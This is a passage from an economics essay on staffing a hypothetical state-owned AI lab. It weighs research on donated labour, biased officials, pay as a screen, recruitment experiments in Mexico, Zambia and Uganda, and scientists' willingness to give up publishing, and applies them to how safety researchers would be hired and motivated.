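The evidence on donated labour is thin. *How important is pro-social behaviour in the delivery of public services?* (2008) compared workers across sectors, allowing for differences between individuals and jobs, and reports that nonprofit staff were significantly more likely to donate labour. But *Private Delivery of Public Services*, a University of Bristol report, found no evidence that such people donate effort only in nonprofits, and the little evidence available suggested the opposite. Both findings can be true if generous workers prefer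 nonprofits but would donate just as much effort elsewhere, so that ownership affects where they work but not how hard.

### Speed in place of profit

A state lab has no shareholders, but it can still fail Francois's condition if its leaders have another use for the time and money that staff save them. Suppose the ten unpaid hours let a state lab finish its 100 hours of testing a day early. A director whose government wants to beat a rival country can then release the model a day sooner, or move the testers to work on new capabilities. Either way, the model gets no extra testing, so a tester who cares about safety again has no reason to stay late. A colleague who believes that winning the race is the best protection would still gladly stay, because her extra hours help the lab move faster.

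To convince staff that their extra work will make the model safer, a state-owned lab could give its safety team a separate budget and a minimum testing period, and let the team spend any time it saves on further tests. A private lab could adopt the same rules, so public ownership is neither necessary nor sufficient for staff to believe this.

A contractor-operated lab has a further weakness. Grout and Yong point out that the purchaser of a service can take the benefit of donated labour even if the provider is a nonprofit. A university that runs a lab has no shareholders, but the government department that pays it may notice that the work costs less than expected and pay less under the next contract. Grout and Yong are particularly concerned about this where the public and private sectors meet, and they expected it to affect Glas Cymru, the not-for-profit company that owns Welsh Water.

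A government that cares deeply about safety would face a different problem. In the rescue example, a manager who valued success for its own sake at 2.5 instead of 0.5 would step in even if he kept none of the profit. Similarly, testers who know that the government will send inspectors whenever they ease off can leave the hard work to the inspectors. The government should probably send inspectors anyway, because a second check on a dangerous model is worth more than the unpaid evening work testers would otherwise do.

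Staff also have to believe that the lab's priorities will last. Ghatak explains that a promise to keep them is hard to check because outsiders can see what a manager did, but only the manager knows whether the circumstances justified it. The director of a state lab might cut testing short because of secret intelligence about a rival. Her staff would see the shorter tests, but most could not tell whether the intelligence was sound.

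An organisation can make a promise more believable by binding itself to a rigid rule. In Ghatak's simple model, a nonprofit always puts the social aim first, even when the commercial choice would be better for society, and a for-profit firm does the reverse. A law setting a minimum testing period would bind a state lab in a similar way. It would also delay the lab in a real emergency, and staff could rely on it only as long as the legislature kept it in place.

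Ghatak's alternative is to appoint managers who care enough about the mission to use their discretion well. If politicians choose the director, staff also have to worry about who will be appointed next. Nonprofit status does not guarantee commitment to the mission either. Ghatak cites Duggan's finding that nonprofit hospitals shifted towards more profitable patients after California reformed Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

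### Biased officials

The argument so far assumes that a state lab wants staff who share its aims. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argues that government agencies should often hire people who don't. Some agencies do best with officials who are more sympathetic than the agency is to the people they deal with, and others with officials who are more hostile.

The 2004 draft, *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, models an official who investigates a case and decides whether a client should get something, such as an operation, a visa or freedom from a tax audit. Her superiors want accurate decisions but can't see how carefully she investigates. Patients want surgery only if they need it, so a doctor who cares about them diagnoses them carefully. Tax cheats would rather have a careless inspector, so an inspector who dislikes them investigates more carefully.

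Complaints strengthen the case for hostility. Clients report errors that harm them but not errors that help them, so superiors correct more of the harmful ones.

At a state lab, the tester's clients would be the teams that build the models and want permission to release them. Suppose permission is worth 1 to the builders whether or not the model is safe, and that safe and unsafe models are equally common. After complaints, managers reverse 60 percent of wrongful refusals, but they discover only 20 percent of wrongful approvals. On average, a wrongful refusal then costs the builders 0.4 and a wrongful approval gains them 0.8. Careless testing benefits them on balance, so a tester who sympathises with them has less reason to be careful than one who distrusts them. The conclusion reverses if the builders want to hear about flaws, perhaps because a flaw would ruin their product or endanger them.

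Prendergast assumes that the official's superiors can see the evidence the official gathers, so her bias affects how hard she looks but not what she reports. Safety tests often need interpretation, and a hostile tester could exaggerate an ambiguous result, so a lab that hired distrustful testers would need someone to check their conclusions.

Prendergast finds that a government agency attracts both the people it most wants and the people it least wants when applicants' views differ widely and the agency can't observe those views. A devoted safety tester applies because she expects to do the job better than whoever would otherwise get it. Someone who regards safety tests as obstruction may also apply, since he could let more models through than someone else in the job would. People with milder views have less reason to apply. The effect is strongest in jobs with a lot of discretion, such as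 deciding whether a powerful model is safe to release.

Higher pay may not raise the average effort of applicants. In Prendergast's model, officials risk losing their wage when a check finds them wrong. If careful testers keep it 90 percent of the time and careless ones 60 percent, a $10,000 raise is worth $9,000 on average to a careful tester and $6,000 to a careless one. More of both then apply, and average effort falls if enough careless people were already close to applying. Once pay is high enough that everybody applies, raising it further no longer worsens the mix of applicants.

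All this assumes that applicants care about results, regardless of who achieves them. Prendergast acknowledges the limits of this assumption in his draft, using the example of a pacifist in wartime. The model implies that the pacifist should join the army because he would kill fewer people than the soldier he replaced, but a real pacifist may refuse to take part. His refusal would be an example of what Francois and Vlassopoulos (2008), in *Pro-social Motivation and the Delivery of Social Services*, call action-oriented altruism, a concern with one's own part in the work, rather than the output-oriented altruism that Prendergast's model assumes.

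### Low pay as a screen

Agencies that don't tie pay to performance have a reason to keep wages low. Francois argued in 2004 that high wages attract people with no concern for the mission, who knowingly do poor work because they lose nothing by it. *Making a Difference* (Francois 2013), a revised version of that paper, found that expected output can fall as the wage rises. Even a perfect system of performance pay that cost nothing to run could lead to lower expected output than a well-chosen low wage. The economist Anthony Heyes similarly argued in 2005 that higher pay may fill hospitals with nurses who have less of a vocation.

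However, low pay is a crude way to select committed researchers. It turns away those with good alternatives and can let in lazy workers. Josse Delfgaauw and Robert Dur showed in 2008 that public jobs in which nobody can verify effort attract lazy workers, who may crowd out dedicated ones.

If the agency can pay only a flat salary, a low one can deter able researchers who care only about money and still attract idle ones. In the worked example, the matched researcher accepts 0.055 and works at an effort of 0.5 because she believes in the mission. An able researcher who cares only about money turns the agency down, since she can gain 0.18 at the commercial lab. A third researcher doesn't care about the mission either, and he finds any given amount of effort four times as burdensome. He would gain only 0.045 at the commercial lab, with its bonus of 0.6, so he prefers the agency, where he collects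 0.055 and does nothing.

Some committed people will also stay away because they can do more good with a larger salary. Morduch and Szafarz (2019), in *Altruism and Occupational Choice*, model a worker who can either help a cause directly in a lower-paid nonprofit job or earn more at a company and donate money. A researcher whose private lab paid her three times the state salary could live on a third of her pay and fund two other researchers at a nonprofit, so refusing the state's offer wouldn't mean she was less committed.

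### The owner controls the weights but not the people

Ownership also affects what researchers can take with them when they leave. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore treat a firm as a set of nonhuman assets. The owner decides how to use those assets when no contract does, and can stop anyone else from working with them. A frontier lab's assets include its computers, its code and its model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. A government that nationalised the lab could deny a researcher access to all of these, but she would keep her skill and judgement if she left.

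In Hart and Moore's theory, owning assets encourages people to invest in skills that are useful only with those assets, because nobody can later deny them access. The person whose investment matters most should therefore own the assets. The theory would favour giving key researchers a stake in their lab.

In *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (2001), Besley and Ghatak reach a different conclusion for projects that benefit people whether or not they take part. In their example, a government can improve a school at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity that cares about the children but can't do the work itself. The two can't write a contract about quality, so they bargain after the government has decided whether to invest.

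If the government owns the school, it will run the improved school with or without the charity's money, so the charity gets its 5 for free. The government would spend 2 to gain 1, so it doesn't invest. If the charity owns the school, neither can finish the project alone, and they split the total value of 6 equally. The government now gets 3 for spending 2, so it invests. Besley and Ghatak conclude that the party who values the project most should own it, even if someone else does all the work.

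By this reasoning, a state that valued safe AI more than private investors do should own the lab even if it contributed no expertise. But this may not hold if the two sides want different versions of the project. Besley and Ghatak give the example of a school that could be religious or secular, where the owner's choice makes the school less valuable to the other side and weakens that side's motivation to invest. A lab's choice between military and civilian work could weaken its researchers' motivation in the same way.

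Their assumption that people go on caring about a project after leaving it also changes what a threat to resign is worth. Suppose a researcher's safety work is worth 10 units if she stays and 6 if she leaves, because colleagues can carry on with only part of it. The lab values each unit at 1 and she values each at θ. She could earn her basic salary elsewhere. If she leaves, the lab loses 4 and she loses 4θ. In Besley and Ghatak's model the two sides split the gain from agreement equally, so the extra payment she can get for staying is

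(4 − 4θ)/2 = 2(1 − θ).

| Researcher's view of the project (illustrative) | θ | Lab's loss if she leaves | Her own loss | Extra payment for staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Cares half as much as the lab | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cares as much as the lab | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Cares more than the lab | 1.5 | 4 | 6 | −1 |
| Thinks it harmful | −0.5 | 4 | −2 | 3 |

A researcher who cares more about the work than the lab does would give something up to stay, perhaps by accepting lower pay or an order she disliked, because leaving would damage work she wanted to succeed. Being hard to replace doesn't help her, because it raises her own loss along with the lab's. Besley and Ghatak consider only people who value the project, but the last row extends their formula to someone who opposes it. An opponent would be glad to see the work suffer, so her threat to leave is the most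 believable of all. Managers at a state lab could therefore take the objections of their most devoted safety staff less seriously than those of colleagues who care little.

### The labs left behind

If a state lab attracts safety researchers while private labs keep operating, the effect on AI safety depends partly on what happens at the labs those researchers leave.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared leaving a declining organisation (exit) with complaining in order to change it (voice). One of his examples was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad after the customers who would have complained most loudly switched to lorries. The railways had public funds to fall back on, so losing customers hurt them less than protests would have.

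A state lab could do the same for private AI labs. The researchers most worried about a private lab's conduct would have the strongest reason to move, and their managers might be relieved to see them go. A lab with plenty of money and many applicants could replace them with people who objected less. In Ghatak's model of workplace culture, commitment dies out if too few of the existing staff have it, so the damage could last.

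Suppose a private lab has 20 safety researchers and a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model in a given year. Ten of them leave for a state lab, which raises the private lab's risk to 20 percent and lowers the state lab's from 20 to 10 percent. If a dangerous release from either lab would do equal harm, the total expected harm is unchanged. If the private lab's models are more powerful and would do twice as much harm, the expected harm rises from 0.4 to 0.5, counting a dangerous release from the state lab as 1. Even if the researchers worked better because they shared the state lab's mission, and its risk fell to 5 percent, the total would be 0.45, still higher than before they moved. The move would improve safety if the state lab had the more dangerous models, or if its researchers produced tests and safeguards that private labs then used.

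A state lab can also give critics who stay at a private lab more bargaining power. A researcher with an offer from the state lab can ask her present employer for more testing time and threaten to leave if she doesn't get it. The threat works best if the private lab would lose a lot by her leaving and she would lose little. It is weaker, on Besley and Ghatak's reasoning, if she cares about what the private lab does after she leaves.

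If the state lab is the only lawful frontier developer, researchers who disagree about safety would have to argue inside one organisation instead of separating into rival frontier labs. If researchers who distrust the project agree to join, its leaders could hear objections they would never hear in a lab full of like-minded people. But a manager who ignored these researchers would no longer risk losing them to a competitor.

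Hirschman also saw that when an organisation's actions affect everyone, leaving it offers no real escape. He discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign, since each could tell himself that he might prevent something worse by staying. A safety researcher at a sole state lab could reason the same way after every decision she opposed, and a director who knew this would have little reason to give in to her.

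## Experiments on pay, mission and who applies

In theory, higher public pay could attract more capable applicants, less committed ones, or both. Comparing well-paid agencies with badly paid ones can't show which effect is larger, because the agencies also differ in many other ways. Some economists have therefore worked with employers to advertise the same job differently in randomly chosen places, then compared who applied. The jobs were mostly in rural health and development, which are very different from AI research.

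### A higher salary for Mexican officials

In 2011, Mexico's federal government recruited 350 community development agents for 167 of the country's most marginalised municipalities. Their job was to find out which public services each place lacked and report this to the federal government. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied the recruitment drive, which offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) in 65 localities and 3,750 pesos in another 41, chosen at random. These salaries were at about the 80th and 65th percentiles of wages in the region.

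In total, 2,254 people took a three-hour exam covering reasoning, personality and attitudes to public service. The higher salary drew 26 percent more applicants per site, but numbers varied so much between sites that the difference was not statistically significant. The salary had a clearer effect on who applied. Applicants at the better-paying sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on the reasoning test. The number who had previously earned more than 5,500 pesos roughly doubled.

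Higher pay didn't seem to attract less motivated applicants. Those at the better-paying sites scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about public service. But only about 51 percent of them reported doing charity work in the past year, compared with about 60 percent at the lower-paying sites, though the two groups were equally likely to report having volunteered. All the applicants wanted a job and could guess what a government recruiter would like to hear. Dal Bó and colleagues had them sign an honour code and found no pattern in the data that suggested systematic misreporting.

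The paper explains the questionnaire result with a model in which public-spirited people also tend to earn more elsewhere, so a higher salary attracts applicants who are both more capable and more motivated. If motivation and earning power were unrelated, the model predicts that a higher salary would lower the average applicant's motivation. A state lab would therefore need to know whether the AI researchers with the best outside offers also care most about its mission, which Mexican data can't show.

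### How many more recruits a raise brings

The Mexican experiment also measured how strongly recruitment responds to pay. This elasticity is the percentage change in the number of people an employer can hire divided by the percentage change in pay. The higher salary was 33 percent above the lower one, so a 26 percent increase in applicants gives an elasticity of 0.8 for applications.

Applying is only the first step. Officials drew names at random from the eligible candidates and tried to contact them three or four weeks after the exam. About 43 percent of those selected at the lower salary took the job, compared with 58 percent at the higher one. This is a 35 percent increase, which gives an elasticity of 1.07 for filling a post once the employer has chosen someone. Combining the two steps, with the increases taken to one decimal place (26.3 and 35.2 percent),

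1.263 × 1.352 ≈ 1.71,

so the higher salary would bring in about 71 percent more recruits, and the overall elasticity is 71/33, or about 2.15. This figure is less certain than it looks, since it includes the increase in applicants that could have been chance.

Few candidates at either salary refused the job outright. Most of the difference between the two salary groups came from people the recruiters could no longer reach, perhaps because they had found other work or lost interest. An employer that takes months to make an offer could lose candidates this way without learning that the pay was too low.

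Studies without random assignment have produced elasticities from 0.1 to 3.9. Among those that Dal Bó and colleagues cite, a 10 percent raise for nurses at American veterans' hospitals increased the supply of nurses by at most 2 percent, while the elasticity for Norwegian teachers was 1.4, which implies an increase of about 14 percent for the same raise. The Mexican estimate covers a short period in which other employers had no time to react. Dal Bó and colleagues expect a raise to have less effect once competitors raise their own pay, as private AI labs probably would if a state lab began to hire away their staff.

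Higher pay also made up for unattractive features of the job, an effect economists call a compensating differential. Candidates were randomly assigned to a municipality and learned which one only when they received the offer. At the lower salary, every extra 10 kilometres from home reduced the acceptance rate by 2.7 percentage points. At the higher salary, distance made almost no difference. Drug violence and poverty in the municipality also discouraged people much less when the pay was better, although the estimates for violence were imprecise. A state lab could perhaps use pay in the same way to offset a dull location or a slow clearance process, but the experiment did not test whether higher pay overcomes moral objections to the work.

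### A career or a service to the community

In 2010 the government of Zambia created a new civil-service post, the community health assistant, to replace informal health workers who were often volunteers. Officials hoped that the prospect of promotion would attract skilled people, but worried that it would drive away those who wanted to help their neighbours. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) tested this in 48 districts in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*. Recruitment posters in half the districts advertised a route to better jobs such as nurse or clinical officer, while those in the other half advertised the chance to serve the community. Neither version mentioned pay, and the job was the same.

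Among the 1,585 applicants who came to an interview, those who had seen the career poster had better school exam results (24.8 points on average, compared with 23.3) and were more likely to aim for a higher-ranked job (25 percent, compared with 19 percent). Their average score for prosociality, meaning concern for the community, was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The measure is also open to question because half of it was whether applicants expected to stay in the community long term. Someone who cares a lot about her village may still have to leave it to become a doctor.

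The lower average came from the less skilled applicants. The most skilled applicants in both groups were about equally prosocial, though Ashraf and colleagues could not estimate the gap precisely at each skill level. Their explanation is that a talented person can usually earn more elsewhere, so one who applies for a modest public job probably cares about the work.

Suppose a state lab pays $200,000 a year, and researchers value its mission at between $0 and $100,000 a year. No one with an outside offer above $300,000 will apply, and someone with an offer just under $300,000 will apply only if she values the mission at almost $100,000. If the lab raises its salary to $250,000, the limit rises to $350,000, and again only the most committed of those with offers near the limit will apply. If the lab always hires the applicant with the best outside offer, the raise will get it a more able researcher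 who is no less committed.

However, at any given level of ability, the raise also attracts researchers who are less committed to the mission. A researcher with an outside offer of $280,000 would have applied at the old salary only if the mission was worth at least $80,000 to her. At the new salary, $30,000 is enough. If the value that researchers with such offers place on the mission is spread evenly, its average among applicants falls from $90,000 to $65,000. A lab that picked at random from this group would therefore hire less committed staff.

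In the career districts, Zambia's selection panels favored skill much more than prosociality. Being among the three most skilled applicants at a health post raised a candidate's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, while being among the three most prosocial raised it by 2.5. The panels therefore chose from the most skilled applicants, among whom the two groups hardly differed in prosociality.

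All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion, so any later difference in their work would come from who they were rather than what they expected to gain. To check that their expectations had converged, Ashraf and colleagues had each recruit divide 50 beans among cards describing the job's benefits. On arrival, recruits from the career districts put 38 percent more weight on career prospects than the others did. After training, the two groups gave similar answers.

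The recruits from the career districts did better work. They made 29 percent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In their areas, 30 percent more women gave birth at a health centre, and the share of children under five who were underweight was 25 percent lower. This is good evidence that an ambitious recruit can serve the public well, at least in work that supervisors and researchers can count.

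The career offer was unusually powerful in rural Zambia, where only 4.4 percent of the population had the school certificate the job required and just over half of those people had no paid work. Few recruits advanced in the promised career. By 2019, five of the original 307 had applied for higher professional training, and three had got a place and study leave.

### When high pay makes a job look commercial

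An experiment with a similar health job in Uganda found nearly the opposite. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women as part-time community health promoters. Promoters were not paid for visiting households and checking on pregnant women and new mothers, but they earned money by selling soap, medicines and other goods at a small profit. Their earnings varied so much that BRAC could truthfully advertise different amounts. In some villages the leaflet said that promoters earned at least 7,000 shillings a month (about $2), in others up to 30,000 (about $9), and in others up to 200,000 (about $59). The terms of the job were the same everywhere.

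Erika Deserranno, the economist behind the experiment, wanted to know what the advertised earnings led people to believe about the job. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, describes two parts. In one, 6,845 women read a leaflet and answered questions. About 40 percent of the comparison group thought that promoters put private goals and making money ahead of community health, and the highest advertised earnings raised this share by 6.9 percentage points. In *Does higher pay attract better applicants*, an account of an earlier version of the study, Deserranno adds that the women expected the job to do less good, but did not expect longer hours or harder tasks.

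In the other part, 4,863 women in different villages could apply. On average, two women applied for each vacancy when the advertised earnings were lowest and three when they were highest. A summary of the published paper, *Financial Incentives as Signals*, puts the increase at 36 percent. Women who had never volunteered in health care were more likely to apply when they saw the high figure, while those who had volunteered were less likely to. Deserranno also let the women BRAC hired donate money privately to a health charity. Those who had seen the medium or high figure were more likely to give nothing and less likely to give a lot.

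According to J-PAL, promoters who had seen the highest figure were about 14 percentage points more likely to quit over the next two years than those who had seen the lowest, and they carried out fewer checks on mothers and babies. In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) attributes both results to the loss of socially motivated applicants, who stayed longer and performed better. In response, BRAC now presents the job more as volunteering and says less about the money.

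Some recruits may have quit out of disappointment, however. The highest figure was what the most successful promoters earned, and most new recruits would make far less. Ashraf and colleagues attribute the same drop-outs to recruits discovering that they would earn less than they expected. Deserranno's explanation is supported by her finding that people who donated more were less likely to leave, but recruits who expected too much might also have worked less once they learned what they would earn. A lab that recruited people by talking about safety and then gave them little time for testing could face the same problem, even if it changed no one's pay.

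### Why the results differ

| | Mexico | Zambia | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Dal Bó and colleagues | Ashraf and colleagues | Deserranno |
| What varied | Salary of 3,750 or 5,000 pesos | Poster about community or career | Advertised earnings of $2, $9 or $59 |
| Number of applicants | 26% higher (could be chance) | No clear difference | 36% higher |
| Motivation of applicants | Slightly higher on a questionnaire, mixed on behaviour | Lower on average (could be chance), equal at the top | Lower |
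| How the employer chose | At random among those who passed a reasoning test | Panels favoured the most skilled | One officer chose from two or three applicants |

The studies disagree partly because they measured motivation differently. The favorable result from Mexico is based on a questionnaire, while the unfavorable one from Uganda is based on past volunteering and actual donations. The Mexican applicants at better-paying sites also looked worse on past charity work. If Dal Bó and colleagues had used only that question, the two studies' results would have seemed much closer.

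The difference in pay was also much larger in Uganda. Mexico raised a respectable salary by a third, whereas the highest Ugandan figure was more than 28 times the lowest, for a part-time job the women would otherwise have seen as close to charity work. A modest raise may let people afford to take a public job without changing the nature of the job, but a very large one may suggest that the employer wants something other than public service.

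How much applicants already knew probably matters most. BRAC and its health promoters were new to the villages where it recruited, so the women had little information beyond the leaflet and judged what sort of job it was from the earnings figure. Bénabou and Tirole proposed this mechanism, in which a worker infers bad news from a large reward. The Mexican applicants were applying to their own federal government and had no such reason to infer its intentions from the salary.

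The employers also differed in how well they could make up for a worse pool of applicants through selection. Zambia's panels interviewed nearly five people for each post and could reject those who were neither skilled nor committed. A BRAC officer had much less choice, with two or three applicants per vacancy, and could not select committed people who had not applied.

Even recruitment designed to help doesn't always do so. In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, an experiment on public services in Sierra Leone, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues found that financial incentives and community monitoring mattered, with limited crowding out of motivation, but they reported "no good news" on recruitment.

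### Working for the other side

The recruitment experiments can't show how much harder a given person works for a cause she believes in, because people choose where to apply. To measure this, Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, assigned people to a cause at random. A few weeks before the 2012 American presidential election, they asked college students which party they supported and how strongly, then had them stuff and address letters to independent voters in Ohio for either Barack Obama's or Mitt Romney's campaign. They chose an election so that they could study people who opposed the mission, which they point out would have been nearly impossible with a cancer charity.

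All the students first prepared fundraising letters for their college, which measured how quickly each could work. For the campaign letters, some received only a fixed payment, while others also received 50 cents or a dollar per letter. Students working for their own candidate produced 72 percent more letters than those working for his opponent. Some of this gap came from students who declined to do the work, and the rest from slower work by those who agreed.

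Workers assigned to a mission they supported produced about a quarter more than students with no strong feelings either way, while those assigned to a mission they opposed produced 43 percent less. Avoiding opponents could therefore matter more than finding enthusiasts for an employer with a controversial mission.

Payment per letter raised output by 13 percent among matched students and by 86 percent among mismatched ones. The second increase recovered more than two-thirds of the output lost to the poor match. Under Besley and Ghatak's formula, in which effort is the sum of bonus and mission, both groups would produce the same number of extra letters, but the mismatched students' increase was larger. Carpenter and Gong found no sign that the money reduced the matched students' enthusiasm. In the journal version, Carpenter and Gong (2016) again conclude that performance pay works mainly on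 mismatched workers.

A dollar a letter can persuade many students to help a politician they oppose, but a large salary may not persuade a researcher to help build something she thinks could kill people. The students risked very little, since one afternoon's letters would hardly change an election and nobody's reputation or career depended on them.

Other experiments found weaker effects of mission. Carpenter and Gong describe an early version of a laboratory study by Fehrler and Kosfeld, in which participants' effort could benefit a charity. The average increase in effort was not statistically significant. The charity made a clear difference only when employers could screen workers by offering a lower-paying contract, which attracted those who cared about the charity. In online experiments by Tonin and Vlassopoulos, people worked slightly harder for a charitable cause, and much of the increase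 came from women.

These results suggest that a mission moves a minority of people a good deal and most people hardly at all. Averages from the general population would therefore be a poor guide to AI safety researchers, many of whom picked their field because of its mission. The closest parallel is an online experiment in *Incentives for Motivated Agents* (Gerhards, 2013) with employees of a humanitarian organisation. At any given rate of pay, they chose higher effort for a project whose mission they shared. Very high pay seemed to crowd out some of their motivation, unlike in the election experiment. But they chose a level of effort in a game and did no actual work, so they may have been more generous with their effort than they would be in a real job.

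Staff also judge why an employer supports a good cause. In *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, Cassar and Meier studied prosocial incentives, such as a company's donations to charity. They argue that workers take these incentives as a sign of what kind of employer they have, and that the incentives can backfire if the company seems to be using them to raise profits. A government may want military power or a victory over a rival from an AI lab, rather than profit. If researchers believed it was advertising safety work mainly to recruit staff for an AI race, the advertising might backfire too.

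### From rural health posts to a state lab

There is little reason to trust the Mexican elasticity for senior safety researchers. It implies that a state lab could hire about 21 percent more people by raising its salaries 10 percent. But only 14 percent of the Mexican applicants had a job when they applied, so few had an employer who could make a counteroffer. The Mexican salaries were also good by local standards, whereas a state lab would probably start with pay well below its competitors'. If it paid a small fraction of what a researcher earns now, a 10 percent raise might make no difference.

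The Ugandan result depends less on how much the job paid than on how little applicants knew about it, and recruits to a secret government project would also know little. If they can't learn in advance what the lab builds or who will use it, they have to guess from what they can see, such as the salary, the clearance forms and the department that signs the offer. Unusually high pay from a defence ministry might then put off the people who care most about safety. The same salary would be easier to explain at a civilian lab with a published testing budget, much as applicants in Mexico didn't read anything bad into the salary of an employer they knew. Openness about the work could therefore reduce the risk that higher pay puts these people off.

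The approach used in Zambia, attracting a larger and abler pool and then selecting well from it, should work for junior posts, where many people are finishing training fellowships. It would be much harder to use for experienced researchers. A lab that needs thirty and receives forty applications can't reject many, so its staff will largely reflect who applied. The argument that able applicants must be committed is also weaker if the lab offers something else they want. A state lab with exclusive access to the newest models or to vast computing power could attract brilliant people who have no interest in safety.

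A state lab's applicants would also disagree about what serving the public means. No one in Zambia or Uganda opposed healthier children, so prosocial applicants made good recruits. A prosocial AI researcher, however, might think it most responsible either to join the national project or to refuse. A general test of public spirit, like the questionnaire in Mexico, would not distinguish applicants who hold one view from those who hold the other.

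The election experiment is the closest comparison for a takeover, because staff of a nationalised company would be working for a cause they hadn't chosen. Some would be pleased, and others would be like Democrats assigned to stuff envelopes for Romney. In the experiment, paying per letter recovered most of the output lost to this kind of mismatch, but only because the letters were easy to count. A state lab would have no equally good measure of its safety researchers' effort.

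## Studies of scientists, officials and AI researchers

Safety researchers resemble scientists choosing between employers, or senior officials after a change of government, more than they resemble rural health workers. Economists and political scientists have studied such scientists and officials, but they did not assign jobs or governments at random, so they had to separate the effect of the mission from differences between people in other ways. Surveys of AI researchers cover the most similar group, but they record only what people say they would do.

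### The price of permission to publish

Scientists build their reputations by publishing, which they can't do in a secret lab. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) tried to estimate the monetary value of being able to publish. He explains that one can't tell from theory alone whether jobs that allow publishing should pay less or more. Scientists may accept a lower salary because they enjoy taking part in open science. But a firm whose staff take part may also learn of new discoveries earlier, become more productive and share the gain with its staff through higher pay.

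Comparing the salaries of scientists whose jobs do and don't allow publishing is a misleading way to measure how much pay they give up to publish, because able scientists have the most to gain from publishing and firms that employ them are more likely to allow it. Suppose a star biologist has offers of $80,000 from a firm that lets her publish and $100,000 from one that doesn't, while an average biologist has offers of $60,000 and $75,000. The star takes the $80,000 job and the average biologist takes the $75,000 one. Comparing their salaries would suggest that jobs that allow publishing pay $5,000 more, although for both scientists the offer that allowed it was 20 percent lower.

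Stern therefore asked biologists near the end of a job search about every offer they had received. A biologist's talent, training and record are the same across all her offers, so they can't explain why one offer was higher than another. His statistical model gives each scientist her own baseline salary and uses only the differences between her offers. Earlier researchers had tried to solve the problem by following people who changed jobs, but those people are often badly matched to their first employer or have gained new skills since joining.

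In 1998 and 1999, he collected 166 research job offers made to 66 biologists, with an average salary of just over $60,000. When he compared offers across different people, permission to publish barely affected pay. When he compared offers to the same person, jobs with permission paid about a quarter less. This discount was smaller and less certain when he left out academic jobs. Firms that rewarded publication also paid less, even when he left out academic jobs. Moving from the weakest to the strongest incentives to publish lowered the salary by about 20 percent.

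The design controls for the scientist's ability but not for every other difference between the jobs. Stern checked that the result didn't come from differences in promotion prospects, stock options or type of employer. But if firms that allow publishing also tend to be more pleasant places to work, scientists may be accepting part of the discount for that reason. The number of offers is also small. More than nine in ten permitted publishing, so the estimated discount depends on at most about a dozen that did not.

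### Scientists who would give it up for nothing

An average can hide large differences in how much pay scientists would give up to be able to publish. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering, all about to look for work, how they would choose between industrial jobs that allowed publishing and better-paid ones that did not. Some were unwilling to give up publishing, but many others would choose the higher pay.

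An earlier survey by the same researchers, *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary at which they would accept a research job in a firm. It varied the firm's publishing policy and kept everything else about the job the same. The difference between a scientist's answers under the two policies is the price she puts on publishing. These prices varied widely, and some scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

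Stern's discount and these answers can both be right because they measure different things. The extra pay that secretive employers have to offer depends on how many people they need. Suppose three out of ten scientists would give up publishing for nothing, four would ask for an extra $10,000 and three would ask for an extra $40,000. A secretive employer that pays everyone alike could hire three of them without offering extra pay, but it would have to pay each scientist an extra $10,000 to hire seven, or an extra $40,000 to hire all ten.

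On this reasoning, however, the discount Stern found is surprisingly large. So few jobs in his sample forbade publishing that scientists who didn't care about it could perhaps have filled them without extra pay. One explanation is that the secretive firms wanted particularly able people. Sauermann and Roach found that abler scientists ask for more pay to give up publishing, because they care more about it. They conclude that a firm can save money by hiring scientists who are indifferent to publishing, but risks a less able workforce. They also conclude that a firm that forbids publishing is unlikely to attract the best scientists. Another explanation is that Stern's small sample exaggerated the discount.

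### What secrecy would cost a state lab

Private labs also keep much of what they know about training their newest models secret, for commercial reasons and sometimes for safety. A state lab would therefore have to compensate a researcher only for secrecy beyond what she already accepts. If her current employer lets her publish on interpretability but not on training methods, she would lose little by moving to a state lab with the same rule, but a great deal by moving to one that classified everything.

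Suppose she earns $400,000 at the private lab and the state lab would forbid all publication. If Stern's estimate applied to her as a percentage, the state lab would have to pay her about $524,000. But the biologists were choosing between jobs that paid around $60,000, where the same percentage is only about $19,000 a year. If scientists want a fixed sum for giving up publication, rather than a share of their salary, the ban would add less than 5 percent to the cost of hiring her, before allowing for inflation. Neither study shows which calculation is right for people with such high salaries.

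Many people at private AI labs have already chosen industry over a university. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that doctoral students who preferred industry cared less about open science than those who preferred academic careers, and more about salary and access to resources. A state lab that recruited from private labs might therefore lose fewer people because of secrecy than one that recruited from universities, but more because of low pay. Generous computing power might help it attract researchers from private labs.

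The reason a researcher wants to publish also matters. Sauermann and Roach distinguish researchers who want to advance science from those who want better career prospects or funding for later work. They suggest that someone who accepts a lower salary because publications will help her career may ask for higher pay later, or leave. A state lab could circulate papers among colleagues with clearance and help researchers find their next job. This would partly satisfy researchers who want recognition, but not those who want their results to be public.

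Safety researchers have a further reason to publish, which biologists in industry mostly lack. A method for detecting deception in an AI system prevents more harm if every developer can use it, and a secret lab might keep it from the others. A researcher who wants to reduce the total risk could mind this far more than losing credit, and extra pay would not make up for it. She might welcome secrecy for other results, such as a way to remove a model's safeguards. A state lab that published its safety methods and kept dangerous findings secret could therefore suit her better than one that published everything or nothing.

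### Officials under a president they oppose

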